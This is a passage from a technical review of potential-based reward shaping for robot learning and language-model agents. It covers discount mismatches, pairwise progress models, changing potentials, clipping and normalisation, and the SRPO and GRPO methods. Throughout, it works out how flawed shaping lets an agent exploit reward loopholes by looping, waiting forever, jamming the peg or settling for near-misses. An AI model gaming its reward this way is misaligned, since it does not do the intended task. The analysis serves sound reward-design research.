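The opposite mismatch can make immediate failure score higher than eventual success. Suppose the return uses a discount factor of 0.99 per control step but the shaping reward uses 0.904. Holding the peg on the rim then gives a reward of −0.086 per step. If the robot needs another 15 steps of careful alignment before an insertion that is certain to succeed, it earns −1.12 in total, whereas dropping the peg at once earns −0.9.

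The correct shaping reward for a chunk of k steps is γ^k Φ(s_(t+k)) − Φ(s_t). This follows from the continuous-time formula that Tan and colleagues use, because a chunk lasts k times as long as a control step. The exponent should be the number of steps the robot actually took. If a safety controller interrupts a ten-step chunk after four steps, the correct discount factor is 0.99^4 = 0.961 in both the return and the shaping reward.

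### Models that compare two images

Some progress models take two images and predict the change in progress between them, instead of scoring each image on its own. If this prediction is used as a reward, it behaves like a change in potential only if all the predictions are differences of one function, which means that they must add up to 0 around every closed loop of states. A network that judges each pair separately is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

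Suppose the model gives +0.10 when the robot lowers the peg and −0.08 when it lifts the peg back to where it was. One round has a discounted sum of 0.10 − 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0208, and repeating it forever yields about 1.05, more than the reward for one success. With consistent scores of +0.10 and −0.10, the same loop would yield 0.05, so nearly all of the gain comes from the small inconsistency.

Checking every pair in both directions would reveal this error but not all others. For example, the model might give +0.10 for the move from pose A to pose B, +0.10 from B to C and −0.15 from C back to A. Even if each score is the exact negative of the score for the reverse move, a robot that repeats this cycle gains 0.05 every time.

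The training labels in Tan and colleagues' *Robo-Dopamine* would create such loops even if the model predicted them perfectly. They scale gains and losses differently, so moving from a progress of 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.5, while moving back gives −0.43. If the robot received these labels as rewards, moving back and forth forever would earn a discounted return of about 3.8. The same happens between any two progress values whose sum is greater than 1, which are mostly in the second half of the task.

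Tan and colleagues avoid this by converting the predictions back into progress before they compute the reward. If the running total is 0.4, a prediction of 0.5 adds half of the remaining 0.6 and raises the total to 0.7. They average this total with two other estimates, one from comparing the current image with the start of the task and one from comparing it with the goal. Both comparisons use a fixed reference image, so a given image always gets the same score from each, and that score can serve as a potential.

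The running total can give the same pose two different scores. If the model predicts −0.35 for the way back instead of −0.43, the total falls from 0.7 to 0.455, although the robot has returned to the pose that first scored 0.4. The shaping rewards still telescope as long as the code stores 0.455 when the robot arrives and subtracts the same 0.455 when it leaves.

### Potentials that change during training

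Engineers sometimes continue to train the progress model while the policy learns. Ayalew and colleagues did so to lower the scores of their agent's own attempts. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that a changing potential can still preserve the ranking of policies if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s),

where Φ_t is the version of the potential in use at step t. Each state then has the same version in both of its terms.

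The obvious way to write the code is different. It computes both terms of each reward with whatever version is current. Every single reward then has the correct potential-based form, but the episode as a whole does not telescope. If the model changes after step t, the agent gains the old score for reaching s_(t+1) and loses the new score for leaving it. The leftover is

γ^(t+1) [Φ_old(s_(t+1)) − Φ_new(s_(t+1))].

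If an update lowers the rim's score from 0.9 to 0.5 while the robot is there, the robot keeps up to 0.4 of shaping reward, depending on how late in the episode this happens. Updating the model only between episodes removes the problem. The constant −Φ(s₀) then varies between episodes, but the agent cannot change it within an episode.

That is not enough for algorithms with a replay buffer, which stores past steps for repeated use. The buffer contains steps from before and after each update, so the engineer has to decide which version of the potential their rewards should use. The worst choice is to recompute only the arrival term with the current model. Suppose the buffer contains a step of waiting on the rim, recorded when the model gave the rim 0.9, and the current model gives it 0.95. The reward becomes 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.0405 instead of −0.009. A critic trained on this reward would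 value waiting forever at about 4, four times the value of a success.

Keeping the original rewards preserves the formula along each recorded episode. But, as Bahrpeyma points out, a batch drawn from the buffer is not an episode. It may combine moves onto the rim recorded when the rim scored 0.9 with moves off the rim recorded when it scored 0.5. If the neighbouring pose scored 0.5 throughout, the reward would be 0.391 for moving onto the rim and −0.005 for moving off it. A critic trained only on those records would assign a value of about 19 to going back and forth forever. A less extreme mixture causes the same kind of error.

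The third choice is to recompute both terms with the current version. All rewards in the batch then come from one fixed potential, so the agent can't gain shaping reward by going around a loop. But the correct value of every state changes with each update to the potential. When the score of the rim falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its shaped value rises by 0.4, and the critic has to learn the new value. Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for long periods and emptying or reweighting the buffer at each change, but found no controlled study that compares these choices. The choice doesn't arise for algorithms that learn only from fresh episodes, though their critic still has to adjust as the potential changes.

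A paper can easily omit how stored rewards are recomputed. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Müller and Kudenko (2026) that updates a potential using a vision-language model's preferences between recordings. Müller and Kudenko claim that Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee applies to it, but their description leaves unclear how they recompute stored rewards, so Bahrpeyma treats the claim as unverified.

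A fixed model can cause the same kind of leftover if its output is noisy. Suppose the code computes each frame's score twice, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors average to 0, so they don't change the ranking of policies by expected return. However, they give the return of a single endless episode a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the value of a success. Computing each score once and storing it reduces this to 0.05, the error in the first frame's score.

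A systematic difference between the two estimates is worse. A model that scores short clips might rate a frame 0.02 higher when it is the last frame of the clip than when it is the first. The agent then gains an extra 0.02 at every step, which adds up to 1.98 over an endless episode after discounting. It can collect almost twice the value of a success by doing anything that keeps the episode going.

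### Clipping, normalisation and paying only for records

Learning code often processes rewards before the algorithm uses them, to keep their size manageable. One such step replaces negative changes in progress with 0, which lets an agent collect reward by going in circles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the resulting rewards around any closed loop add up, before discounting, to half the total movement of the potential, ½ Σ |Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)|. This sum is positive unless the potential is constant along the loop.

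Clipping gains and losses at the same size can also create profitable loops. Suppose the code limits each shaping reward to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. The robot lowers the peg in four small moves, raising the potential from 0.60 to 0.80, and then pulls the peg back up in a single move. The four gains of about 0.04 each are unchanged, but the loss of 0.206 shrinks to 0.1. If the robot repeats this forever, it earns a discounted total of about 1.5 in shaping reward. If shaping rewards are too large, scaling down the potential reduces them and keeps the theorem's guarantee. Clipping the potential, for example to the range from 0 to 1, is also safe, because the clipped potential is still a fixed function of the state.

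Normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, and some versions also subtract a running mean. Dividing all rewards by one constant is harmless, but changing the divisor mid-episode acts like changing the potential. If the divisor rises from 0.50 to 0.55 while the robot is on the rim, the robot gains 0.9/0.50 on arrival and loses 0.9/0.55 on departure, a net gain of 0.16 before discounting. Using one divisor for a whole episode or batch avoids this.

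Subtracting a mean does more harm because it adds a constant to every step, which favors either long or short episodes, depending on the constant's sign. If the running mean is −0.005, subtracting it adds 0.005 per step, which is worth 0.5 to a robot that waits forever but only 0.005 to one that tries at once. Trying is then better than waiting only when p is above about 0.5. This problem can occur without shaping, but shaping makes it more likely because the success reward alone never has a negative mean.

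Another idea is to reward the agent only when its progress exceeds the highest value it has reached so far in the episode. The agent then cannot collect reward by repeating a loop, because it cannot set the same record twice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a relevant objection to one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone, which is that they can still change which course of action is best even though they do not accumulate.

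For example, suppose the robot holds the peg at progress 0.5. It can force the peg into a position that scores 0.95 but jams it permanently, for a reward of 0.45. Or it can attempt the task properly, which succeeds with probability p and otherwise gains nothing. The expected reward for that attempt is 1.5p, counting 1 for success and 0.5 for the new record, so jamming the peg gives more reward whenever p is below 0.3. Using the record itself as the potential fixes this. If M_t is the highest progress up to step t, the code adds a reward of γM_(t+1) − M_t at each step and sets M to 0 when the episode ends. The robot then loses the reward it received for the record, so jamming the peg is worth no more than doing nothing.

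### Why one stored number per time step is enough

The record M_t is not a function of the current state. Two robots in the same pose can have different records because one of them was closer to success earlier. The running total of a model that compares images also depends on the past, and a camera image may not show the full state. The proof still holds in all these cases because it does not require Φ to be a function of the state. It requires only one number Φ_t for each time step, the same on arrival and on departure, and the sum again reduces to γ^T Φ_T − Φ₀. The code should therefore compute one score when a frame arrives, store it, and use the stored number in both rewards.

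The first score must be fixed before the agent acts. A video model that looks at a complete recording before scoring any frame can violate this requirement, because the first frame's score may depend on how the attempt turned out. If the model gives the first frame 0.10 in recordings that end badly and 0 in those that end well, the difference of 0.10 stays in the return. Similarly, the potential subtracted at a later step must not depend on the action the agent is about to choose. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* states this as a requirement that, at each step, the expected final term minus the current potential be the same for every available action.

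The same paper describes Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), a method that uses this freedom to make almost any added reward safe. PBIM gives the agent the extra rewards during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. The rewards may depend on the entire past, but not on future actions. The subtraction has to undo the discount, so a reward of 0.1 at the first step requires subtracting about 0.27 if the episode ends 100 steps later, and about 15 if it ends after 500. In long tasks, therefore, the agent faces a final penalty far larger than the success reward, even though the guarantee holds.

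History also creates a difficulty for the critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that potential-based shaping leaves the critic's one-step errors unchanged if the critic has learned V − Φ:

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = R + γV(s′) − V(s).

This requires a potential of 0 in terminal states, correct bootstrapping at the time limit and unnormalised rewards. The critic's inputs must also determine Φ. In the experiments, the potential depends on the agent's position on the map, but the critic's input covers only a small area around the agent. If the potential depends on history, even an image of the whole scene may not be enough. If the robot's record is 0.95 in one episode and 0.60 in another, the shaped values of the same image differ by 0.35. Giving the critic this record as an additional input would remove the ambiguity.

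### The attempt to turn any advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) designed their method of converting arbitrary rewards for input such as a person's advice about single actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, a correction that Harutyunyan co-wrote with Behboudian and colleagues, explains how the method works and why it fails.

The method learns a potential for every combination of state and action. After each step it moves Φ(s, a) a little towards the target

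−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

where A is the advice and a′ is the next action. Once Φ has settled at this target, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. The agent thus receives the advice it was meant to receive, and the reward has the form of a difference of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaped values differ from the original ones only by the initial potential Φ₀. If Φ₀ is 0 everywhere, they concluded, the agent can simply choose the action with the highest shaped value.

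There is reason for suspicion even before looking at the proof. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice, the agent is training on the success reward plus the advice, and arbitrary advice can certainly change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues located the mistake in the telescoping sum. When an agent acts at step t, the term that remains is not Φ₀ but the current potential:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

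The formula with Φ₀ is correct only for the first action. After that, the agent compares actions whose values have shifted by different amounts. In the wait-or-try task, suppose the advice reward is 0.1 for each step of waiting and 0 for trying. For a robot that keeps waiting, the potential of waiting settles at −0.1/0.01 = −10, and the potential of trying is 0. The shaped values are then 10 for waiting and p for trying, so the robot waits. Adding the current potentials back gives the original values, 0 and p.

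Their counterexample was a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The advice gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal, and the discount factor was 0.3. An agent next to the goal receives 1 for entering it, which ends the episode. If it steps away instead, it also receives 1 and can still reach the goal two steps later, for a total of at least 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. Over 50 runs, the agent using the 2015 method did not converge to the shortest path, and more exploration early in training did not help. An agent that added the current potential back before choosing an action did find the shortest path. The failure had gone unnoticed because the original study tested only helpful advice, on a larger grid and a cart-pole balancing task.

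The correction restores the guarantee, but when Behboudian and colleagues changed the advice to reward moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without any advice. They attribute this to the potential, which keeps changing. Positive advice makes the potentials of recommended actions more and more negative, so the potential the agent adds back is lower than those used in its earlier rewards. The correction therefore disfavours the actions that the advice recommends. They proposed PIES instead, which phases the advice out during training.

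## How shaping changes learning speed

The theorem compares only finished policies, so it is consistent with the corrected agent's slow learning. During training, the agent makes many small corrections to estimates that start out wrong. Shaping changes those early estimates, which affects the actions the agent tries first and how long it persists with them.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

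The effect is easiest to see in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After each step, it subtracts the old estimate from r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The difference is called the temporal-difference error. The algorithm multiplies this error by the learning rate α and adds the result to the old estimate.

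Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards, while the other instead has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. Wiewiora proved that the same experience produces the same errors in both tables, so their values always differ by exactly Φ(s). The potential contributes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each error, through the reward in the first learner and through the stored values in the second.

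Suppose the peg is above the hole, at progress 0.6. The robot lowers it to the rim, at progress 0.9, and then inserts it. The table shows both learners with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5. The shaped learner's values start at 0.

| Step | Error in both tables | Value with shaping | Value without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the peg | 0.291 | 0 → 0.146 | 0.6 → 0.746 |
| Insert the peg | 0.100 | 0 → 0.050 | 0.9 → 0.950 |
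| Lower the peg in the next episode | 0.195 | 0.146 → 0.243 | 0.746 → 0.843 |

Without shaping or special starting values, a learner has an error of 0 the first time it lowers the peg. It doesn't learn that this movement is useful until the second episode, after a success. Shaping provides that information before any success.

The two learners also behave alike. Common rules for choosing actions, such as taking the highest-valued action except for an occasional random one, depend only on the differences between values in a state, and Φ(s) adds the same amount to all of them. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, since the proof assumes that both learners see the same samples. This objection is weak when values are stored in a table, because learners with the same action probabilities are equally likely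 to produce any given sequence of samples. It is stronger for neural networks, where updating the value of one image also changes the values of others.

Wiewiora uses this result to warn that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values start too high, that time grows only polynomially in deterministic environments. An agent that tries an overvalued action lowers its estimate and moves on to an untried one, but it may never try an undervalued action if a mediocre one already looks better. High starting values can also slow learning, since the agent may try nearly everything before it settles on a policy.

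### The ideal potential, its offset and its scale

The best potential in principle is V*(s), the expected return of an optimal policy from state s. With this potential, the optimal value of every state becomes V* − V* = 0. The best action in each state has an average shaped reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative average. The agent can therefore judge an action by its immediate consequences instead of tracing a success back through hundreds of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that Ng and colleagues recommended this choice but thought that potentials very different from V* could also help.

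Learning can be slow even with this potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid with the exact V* as the potential. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the learner did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to become stable, because untried actions tied with the best ones. Müller and Kudenko report 0.01 as the best starting value, but their explanation implies that it should be slightly below 0, so the sign may be a misprint.

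Setting the starting values of a neural network is difficult, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. If all values start at Q₀ and an ordinary step has reward r, they add the constant r/(1 − γ) − Q₀ to Φ in every non-terminal state. With a success reward, r is 0, so the rule subtracts the starting value from Φ. For example, if an untrained critic outputs 0.3 for every image, the potential should be Φ − 0.3. In their grid experiments with starting values of −1, 0 and 1, only the constant that matched the starting value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

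Müller and Kudenko also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, agents learned faster with shaping than without it when the shift had the correct sign or there was no shift. Shifts of the wrong sign brought performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, the shift that cancels this penalty produced the most reliable policies. The researchers did not try to match the networks' initial values, because a network's output for a state can change before the agent visits that state.

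A large negative offset makes every way of ending an episode look attractive, just as stepping into lava looked attractive in the earlier grid world. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, the offset is about −20, so any ending brings a shaping reward of roughly 20. Some of the grid agents got stuck returning to a cell where the time limit had once stopped them. The offset also doesn't fix every failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential for agents that were stuck in loops, and the agents kept looping.

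Müller and Kudenko derive that Φ should lie between 0 and 1 when starting values are 0 and the success reward is 1. The last step of a success then earns 1 − Φ(s), which is positive, and the last step of a failure earns −Φ(s), which is negative. A progress estimate fits this range. If an engineer multiplies it by ten, inserting the peg from the rim, where estimated progress is 0.9, earns 1 − 9 = −8. This is still better than dropping the peg, which earns −9, but a learner whose untried actions are still valued at 0 will respond to its first success by trying something else.

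In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a vision-language model's comparisons of camera images and cap it at 0.9 for this reason. They recompute the stored shaping rewards whenever they retrain the potential, so the critic has to adjust its values each time.

### Where progress differs from value

A progress estimate measures how much of a demonstration has passed, while V* depends on how soon and how likely the agent is to succeed from its current situation. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of measure retrospective and the second prospective. Both kinds often rank situations in the same order. Zhao and colleagues inspected 100 pairs of situations from simulated household tasks, and ordering them by remaining plan length matched their own judgement of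 progress every time.

Progress and optimal value differ even in a flawless demonstration. Halfway through a 500-step task, progress is 0.5, but with γ = 0.99 the optimal value is only 0.08. This mismatch can make the reward for a correct step negative. Müller and Kudenko show that an improvement earns a negative shaping reward if it is smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. Each step of the demonstration adds 1/500 = 0.002 to the progress estimate, so the shaping reward turns negative once progress exceeds about 0.2. For the remaining four-fifths of the task, the agent receives a small penalty for doing exactly what the demonstrator did. Standing still brings a larger penalty, so the actions are still ranked correctly, but a learner whose values start at 0 discovers this only by trying the alternatives.

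Müller and Kudenko address this with an exponential potential, such as 32^x for progress x. The smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is then the same at every stage, about 0.003 for γ = 0.99. Dividing the potential by 32 keeps it at or below 1. An exponential curve is also closer to V*, which shrinks by a factor of γ for each remaining step. For the 500-step demonstration, the base that matches V* is about 152, which gives the demonstrator's steps a reward of about 0 instead of a penalty.

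No such formula corrects a wrong progress estimate. Suppose the peg has tilted and jammed on the rim, and the model scores this scene at 0.9. The robot has to lift the peg back to a pose that scores 0.6 and approach again, which takes 30 steps. The labels would count this detour as progress if the demonstrators had regularly made it, but if their pegs never jammed, lifting is scored as lost progress and brings a penalty of 0.306. The robot recovers this amount as it comes back down, but early in training it has no experience of that.

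The optimal value of the jammed pose is 0.99^29 = 0.75, but shaping is equivalent to starting every action there at 0.9. With α = 0.1, each step of waiting lowers the estimated value of waiting by 0.1 per cent. The robot must therefore wait about 190 times before lifting looks better, even if it already knows the correct value of lifting, and it must try every other useless action about as many times. Straight-line distance causes the same problem when there is a wall in front of the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2026 drone study by Zhang and colleagues in which the success rate at 9 metres per second was 0 per cent with straight-line distance and 43.75 per cent with shortest-path distance, though the study's rewards were not potential-based.

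Irreversible mistakes cause the opposite error. If the robot forces the peg into a position from which it can never be removed, the optimal value of that position is 0, but the progress estimate from the image may still be 0.95. At the same learning rate, the agent needs about 1,150 steps in that position to lower its value estimate below 0.3. Until the agent has enough experience to correct such estimates, shaping steers it away from necessary detours and toward states it cannot recover from.

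Müller and Kudenko measured how much error their method tolerates in a simulated door-opening task. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that picked the more advanced of two images with a fixed accuracy, and did 20 training runs at each accuracy level. Compared with using the success reward alone, learning was clearly faster at accuracies of 0.6 and above, and tended to be slower at first below 0.5. Yet all the shaped agents eventually overtook the baseline, even those trained on labels that were always wrong. Müller and Kudenko tentatively attribute this to more efficient exploration. An agent outperforming a sparse-reward baseline is therefore weak evidence that its potential measures progress well.

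### A theorem about learning speed and its assumptions

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee about learning speed, but for a method that uses a guess Ṽ at the optimal value differently from potential-based shaping. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities from these counts and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The guess scales this bonus and caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s), where the factor β, at least 1, allows for error in the guess.

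The cap lets the agent rule out parts of the task. If even the capped value of an action's results is below what the agent can get elsewhere, the agent soon stops choosing that action and no longer visits states reached only through it. The main term in the bound on regret (the total reward lost during learning compared with an optimal policy) then grows with the square root of the number of remaining states instead of all states. In simulated mazes, the gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because it could discard the other half. The gain was much smaller when there was only one direction to explore.

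The proof assumes a finite set of states, each reachable at only one time step, a fixed episode length, a known reward between 0 and 1, and V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. The set of possible camera images is too large to enumerate. A progress estimate also violates the last condition at the first frame. Gupta and colleagues do not discount rewards, so V* is 1 wherever a perfect robot is certain to succeed, but progress at the start is 0, so βṼ is 0 for any finite β. Overestimates satisfy the condition and only waste time. An underestimate, such as the low score for lifting a jammed peg, could lead the agent to discard the only route to success. The simulations do not test this case, because Gupta and colleagues produced Ṽ by rescaling the true V* within the allowed range.

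### What remains once the critic is accurate

Robot learning usually uses a critic instead of a table. Once the critic has learned V − Φ exactly, shaping no longer changes its temporal-difference errors or the policy's training signal. Any gain in speed must therefore come from how learning starts or from persistent errors in the critic.

A new critic that outputs 0 everywhere illustrates the first source. Lowering the peg raises the progress estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, which produces an error of 0.291 with shaping and 0 without it, so only the shaped agent makes the movement more probable. Once insertion from the rim is certain, the correct shaped values are 0.39 above the hole and 0.1 on the rim. When the critic outputs these values, the same movement produces an error of 0.291 + 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.39 = 0, because the critic fully predicts the shaping reward.

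Shaping can help the critic when Φ is close to V, because the critic only has to learn the small difference between them, but it can hinder the critic when Φ jumps between similar images, because the critic then has to learn the jumps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe this conflict for an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings, where the potential supplies information the critic lacks but also makes the critic's target harder to compute from its observations.

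The benefit also depends on how far ahead the algorithm looks. PPO, an actor-critic method, sums the temporal-difference errors of successive steps with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on, commonly with λ = 0.95. At λ = 1 and with a new critic, the shaping rewards up to a terminal state telescope to −Φ(s). The agent was already in s before it chose its action, so this term is the same for every action. Shaping can favour one action over another only if the algorithm gives extra weight to the next few steps.

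### Learning without a critic

Exact shaping has no effect on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a critic-free method that runs a group of attempts from the same start and makes the actions in attempts with above-average returns more probable. Suppose eight attempts start at progress 0.2 and all fail. Their returns are all 0 under the success reward, and all −0.2 with exact shaping and a terminal potential of 0. In both cases no attempt is above average, so the policy learns nothing. When one attempt finally succeeds, shaping lowers its return by 0.2 as well, so the comparison within the group is the same with or without shaping throughout training.

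Keeping the last potential would restore a signal. After 100 steps, an attempt that ends at a potential of 0.9 would have a return of 0.13, and one that ends at 0.3 would have −0.09. But the policy would then learn to stop at near-misses. A critic-free method cannot both use potentials to learn from failures and keep the guarantee. Scoring each step separately does not remove this limit, because with exact shaping the return from step t of a failed attempt is −Φ(s_t), whichever action the agent takes.

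Zhao and colleagues choose to learn from failures. Their agents are language models that act through text in two simulations, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for school science, so the results do not involve robots. For each task, a vision-language model with no further training generates a list of milestones from the task description and one successful expert run. The same model then identifies which milestone the agent has reached. In one example, finding a cup counts as 0.10, picking it up as 0.25 and carrying it to the sink as 0.40.

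The reward at each step is the usual R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99, but Zhao and colleagues sum these rewards with a smaller discount factor, 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, so the potentials no longer cancel. The potential one step ahead keeps a weight of 0.0495, which falls by about 6 per cent for each further step. An attempt that makes progress early and keeps it therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same final state late. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is not policy-invariant.

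The method's return matches, term for term, the sum that PPO would compute with λ = 0.95 if the progress estimate replaced the critic. The progress estimate therefore acts as a critic that never learns from experience. It keeps giving a high value to a pose that looks promising but leads nowhere, whereas a trained critic would eventually lower that value.

For the robot on the rim at 0.9, waiting forever would now return −0.15. If a failed attempt ends at progress 0, trying is better than waiting only when the probability of success is above 0.38. Under exact shaping, any probability above 0 would be enough. Zhao and colleagues reduce this distortion by setting the success reward to 10, which lowers the threshold to about 0.07.

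They compared the method with GRPO using only the outcome reward, for three language models in each simulation. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.90 | 60.50 | 51.56 | 55.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.70 | 72.10 | 66.40 | 74.73 |
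| Qwen3-4B | 48.43 | 53.64 | 42.96 | 46.09 |

The six gains range from 3.13 to 8.33 percentage points and average 5.08. Chance is an unlikely explanation because all six differences are positive, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. The ALFWorld test also has only 134 games, so a gain of 3.4 points amounts to about five games.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of giving up cancellation, because the new method also scores each step separately, whereas the baseline gives every action in an episode the same credit. The new method also uses an expert run that the baseline does not receive. Zhao and colleagues did not run a comparison with the ordinary discount factor of 0.99. They also keep the last potential of failed episodes, which would distinguish one failure from another even if all the intermediate potentials cancelled.

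## Adding the progress estimate directly as a second reward

An engineer who wants a stronger signal than exact shaping gives can drop the potential-based form and add the progress estimate to the success reward with a weight w, so that the agent receives R + wΦ(s′) at each step. A small w is meant to steer the agent towards the goal without letting it earn more reward by staying close to the goal than by reaching it. How small w has to be depends on how long the agent can keep collecting the progress reward and how likely it is to succeed.

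### How small the weight must be

For the robot on the rim, at progress 0.9 with γ = 0.99 and no time limit, waiting forever earns 90w. An attempt to insert the peg earns 1 + w if it succeeds, which happens with probability p, and nothing if the robot loses the peg. Trying is therefore worth p(1 + w), which beats waiting only if

w < p/(90 − p).

At p = 0.5, the weight must be below about 0.0056, and it must be below 0.011 even if the robot is certain to succeed. A weight as small as 0.1 still gives the robot a return of 9 for waiting and at most 1.1 for inserting the peg.

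The limit on w also depends on the horizon. With γ = 0.999, waiting earns 900w, and the limit at p = 0.5 falls to 0.00056. With γ = 0.99 and a time limit of 100 steps that actually ends the task, waiting earns only 57w, and the limit at p = 0.5 rises to 0.0088.

In any task, a policy that succeeds less often can overtake the optimal one by collecting more progress reward. This happens when w exceeds the success return the policy gives up divided by the extra progress return it gains. The largest safe weight is the smallest such ratio among all policies, and finding it requires knowing how well those policies perform. An engineer could instead choose a weight that is safe for a very unreliable robot, but at p = 0.01 the limit is about 0.0001. Lowering the peg from progress 0.6 to 0.9 then raises the reward per step by only 0.00003, which would be hard to distinguish from the critic's errors.

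The limit on w is much higher if the engineer rewards changes in the progress estimate rather than the estimate itself. Waiting then earns nothing and trying earns p + w(p − 0.9), so the limit is p/(0.9 − p), or 1.25 at p = 0.5.

Rewarding success at every step has the same effect. Suppose the episode continues after insertion and the robot receives a success reward of 1 on each step with the peg in the hole. A successful attempt is then worth 100(1 + w), while waiting is still worth 90w. Both rewards now accumulate over the same period, and the limit on w is again p/(0.9 − p). A weight of 0.1, which ruled out insertion before, now makes trying better than waiting whenever p is above 0.08. A weight that works in a simulator where success is rewarded at every step may therefore be far too large for a robot whose episodes end at success.

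A third way to stop progress reward from accumulating is to give it once, at the end of a failed episode. Ignoring discounting, if waiting until the end earns 0.9w and losing the peg earns nothing, trying is better when w is below p/0.9. The table compares the limits on w.

| Probability of success p | Progress paid at every step, success once | Both paid at every step, or only changes in progress paid | Progress paid once, after a failure |
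|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | no limit | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.0056 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

### SRPO: scoring failed episodes as a whole

Adding the estimate directly is appealing for practical reasons. The scores do not have to telescope, so the code needs no special rule for terminal states, and a model can score a whole recording after the attempt ends. Unlike exact shaping, direct addition also lets critic-free methods such as GRPO learn from failures. With a weighted score, for example, a failed attempt that brought the peg to the rim ranks above one that left it on the table.

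Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, use this approach to train vision-language-action models, networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method compares each failed episode with the robot's own successes at the same task. V-JEPA 2, a model pre-trained on video, converts the recording of each episode into a vector. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors of the successful episodes, so that different ways of doing the task can form separate clusters. The distance d from a failed episode to the nearest cluster centre then determines its reward:

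g = 1 for a success, and g = 0.8 × sigmoid((d̄ − d)/σ) for a failure.

Here d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the failed episodes' distances, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The paper's formula has the opposite sign inside the sigmoid, but according to its text, a smaller distance gives a larger reward.

A failure at the average distance scores 0.40, and one that is two standard deviations closer scores 0.70. No failure can reach 0.8, so every success ranks above every failure. But a policy with more successes can still rank below a policy with fewer. Suppose a robot can either reliably produce a near-miss that scores 0.7, or make an attempt that succeeds with probability p and scores 1 on success and 0.1 on failure. At p = 0.5 the attempt averages 0.55, which is worse than the near-miss, and it becomes better only when p is above two-thirds.

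The scores also influence training when some attempts succeed. Suppose a group of eight contains one success, one failure that scores 0.7 and six that score 0.3. The 0.7 failure is above the group average, so training makes its actions more probable, almost half as strongly as it does for the success. Under the success reward alone, training would discourage this failure as much as the others. If six of the eight attempts succeed, a failure that scores 0.7 is below the average, so training discourages it.

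The documentation of a public implementation, siiRL's *SRPO Code Implementation Explained*, gives a slightly different rule. It caps the reward for failures at 0.6 and rescales the distances so that the closest failure at a task gets almost 0.6 and the farthest almost 0, however similar the two are. If no attempt at a task in the batch succeeds, all its failures get 0, because there is nothing to compare them with. SRPO therefore lacks one of the main attractions of the direct form, a signal when every attempt fails. An optional filter also discards any group in which fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the attempts succeed.

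This restriction may be fortunate, because a small weight w does not weaken the progress signal in groups where all attempts fail. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In these groups, the division cancels w, so differences in progress affect the policy at full strength.

Suppose final progress is rewarded with weight w = 0.001, and in each group of eight attempts, four wait on the rim and four try to insert the peg, with success probability p = 0.01. Trying scores 0.01 on average and waiting scores 0.0009, so the weight is well within the limit in the table. But 96 per cent of groups contain no success, and in those groups each waiting attempt gets a normalised score of +1 and each failed try gets −1. Over all groups, trying averages about −0.95, so training makes it less probable. With such a small weight, training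 makes trying more probable only when p is above about 0.25, and reducing w further does not help. The siiRL code allows the division by the group's standard deviation to be omitted, and a small w then does limit the influence of the progress reward.

### What SRPO achieved

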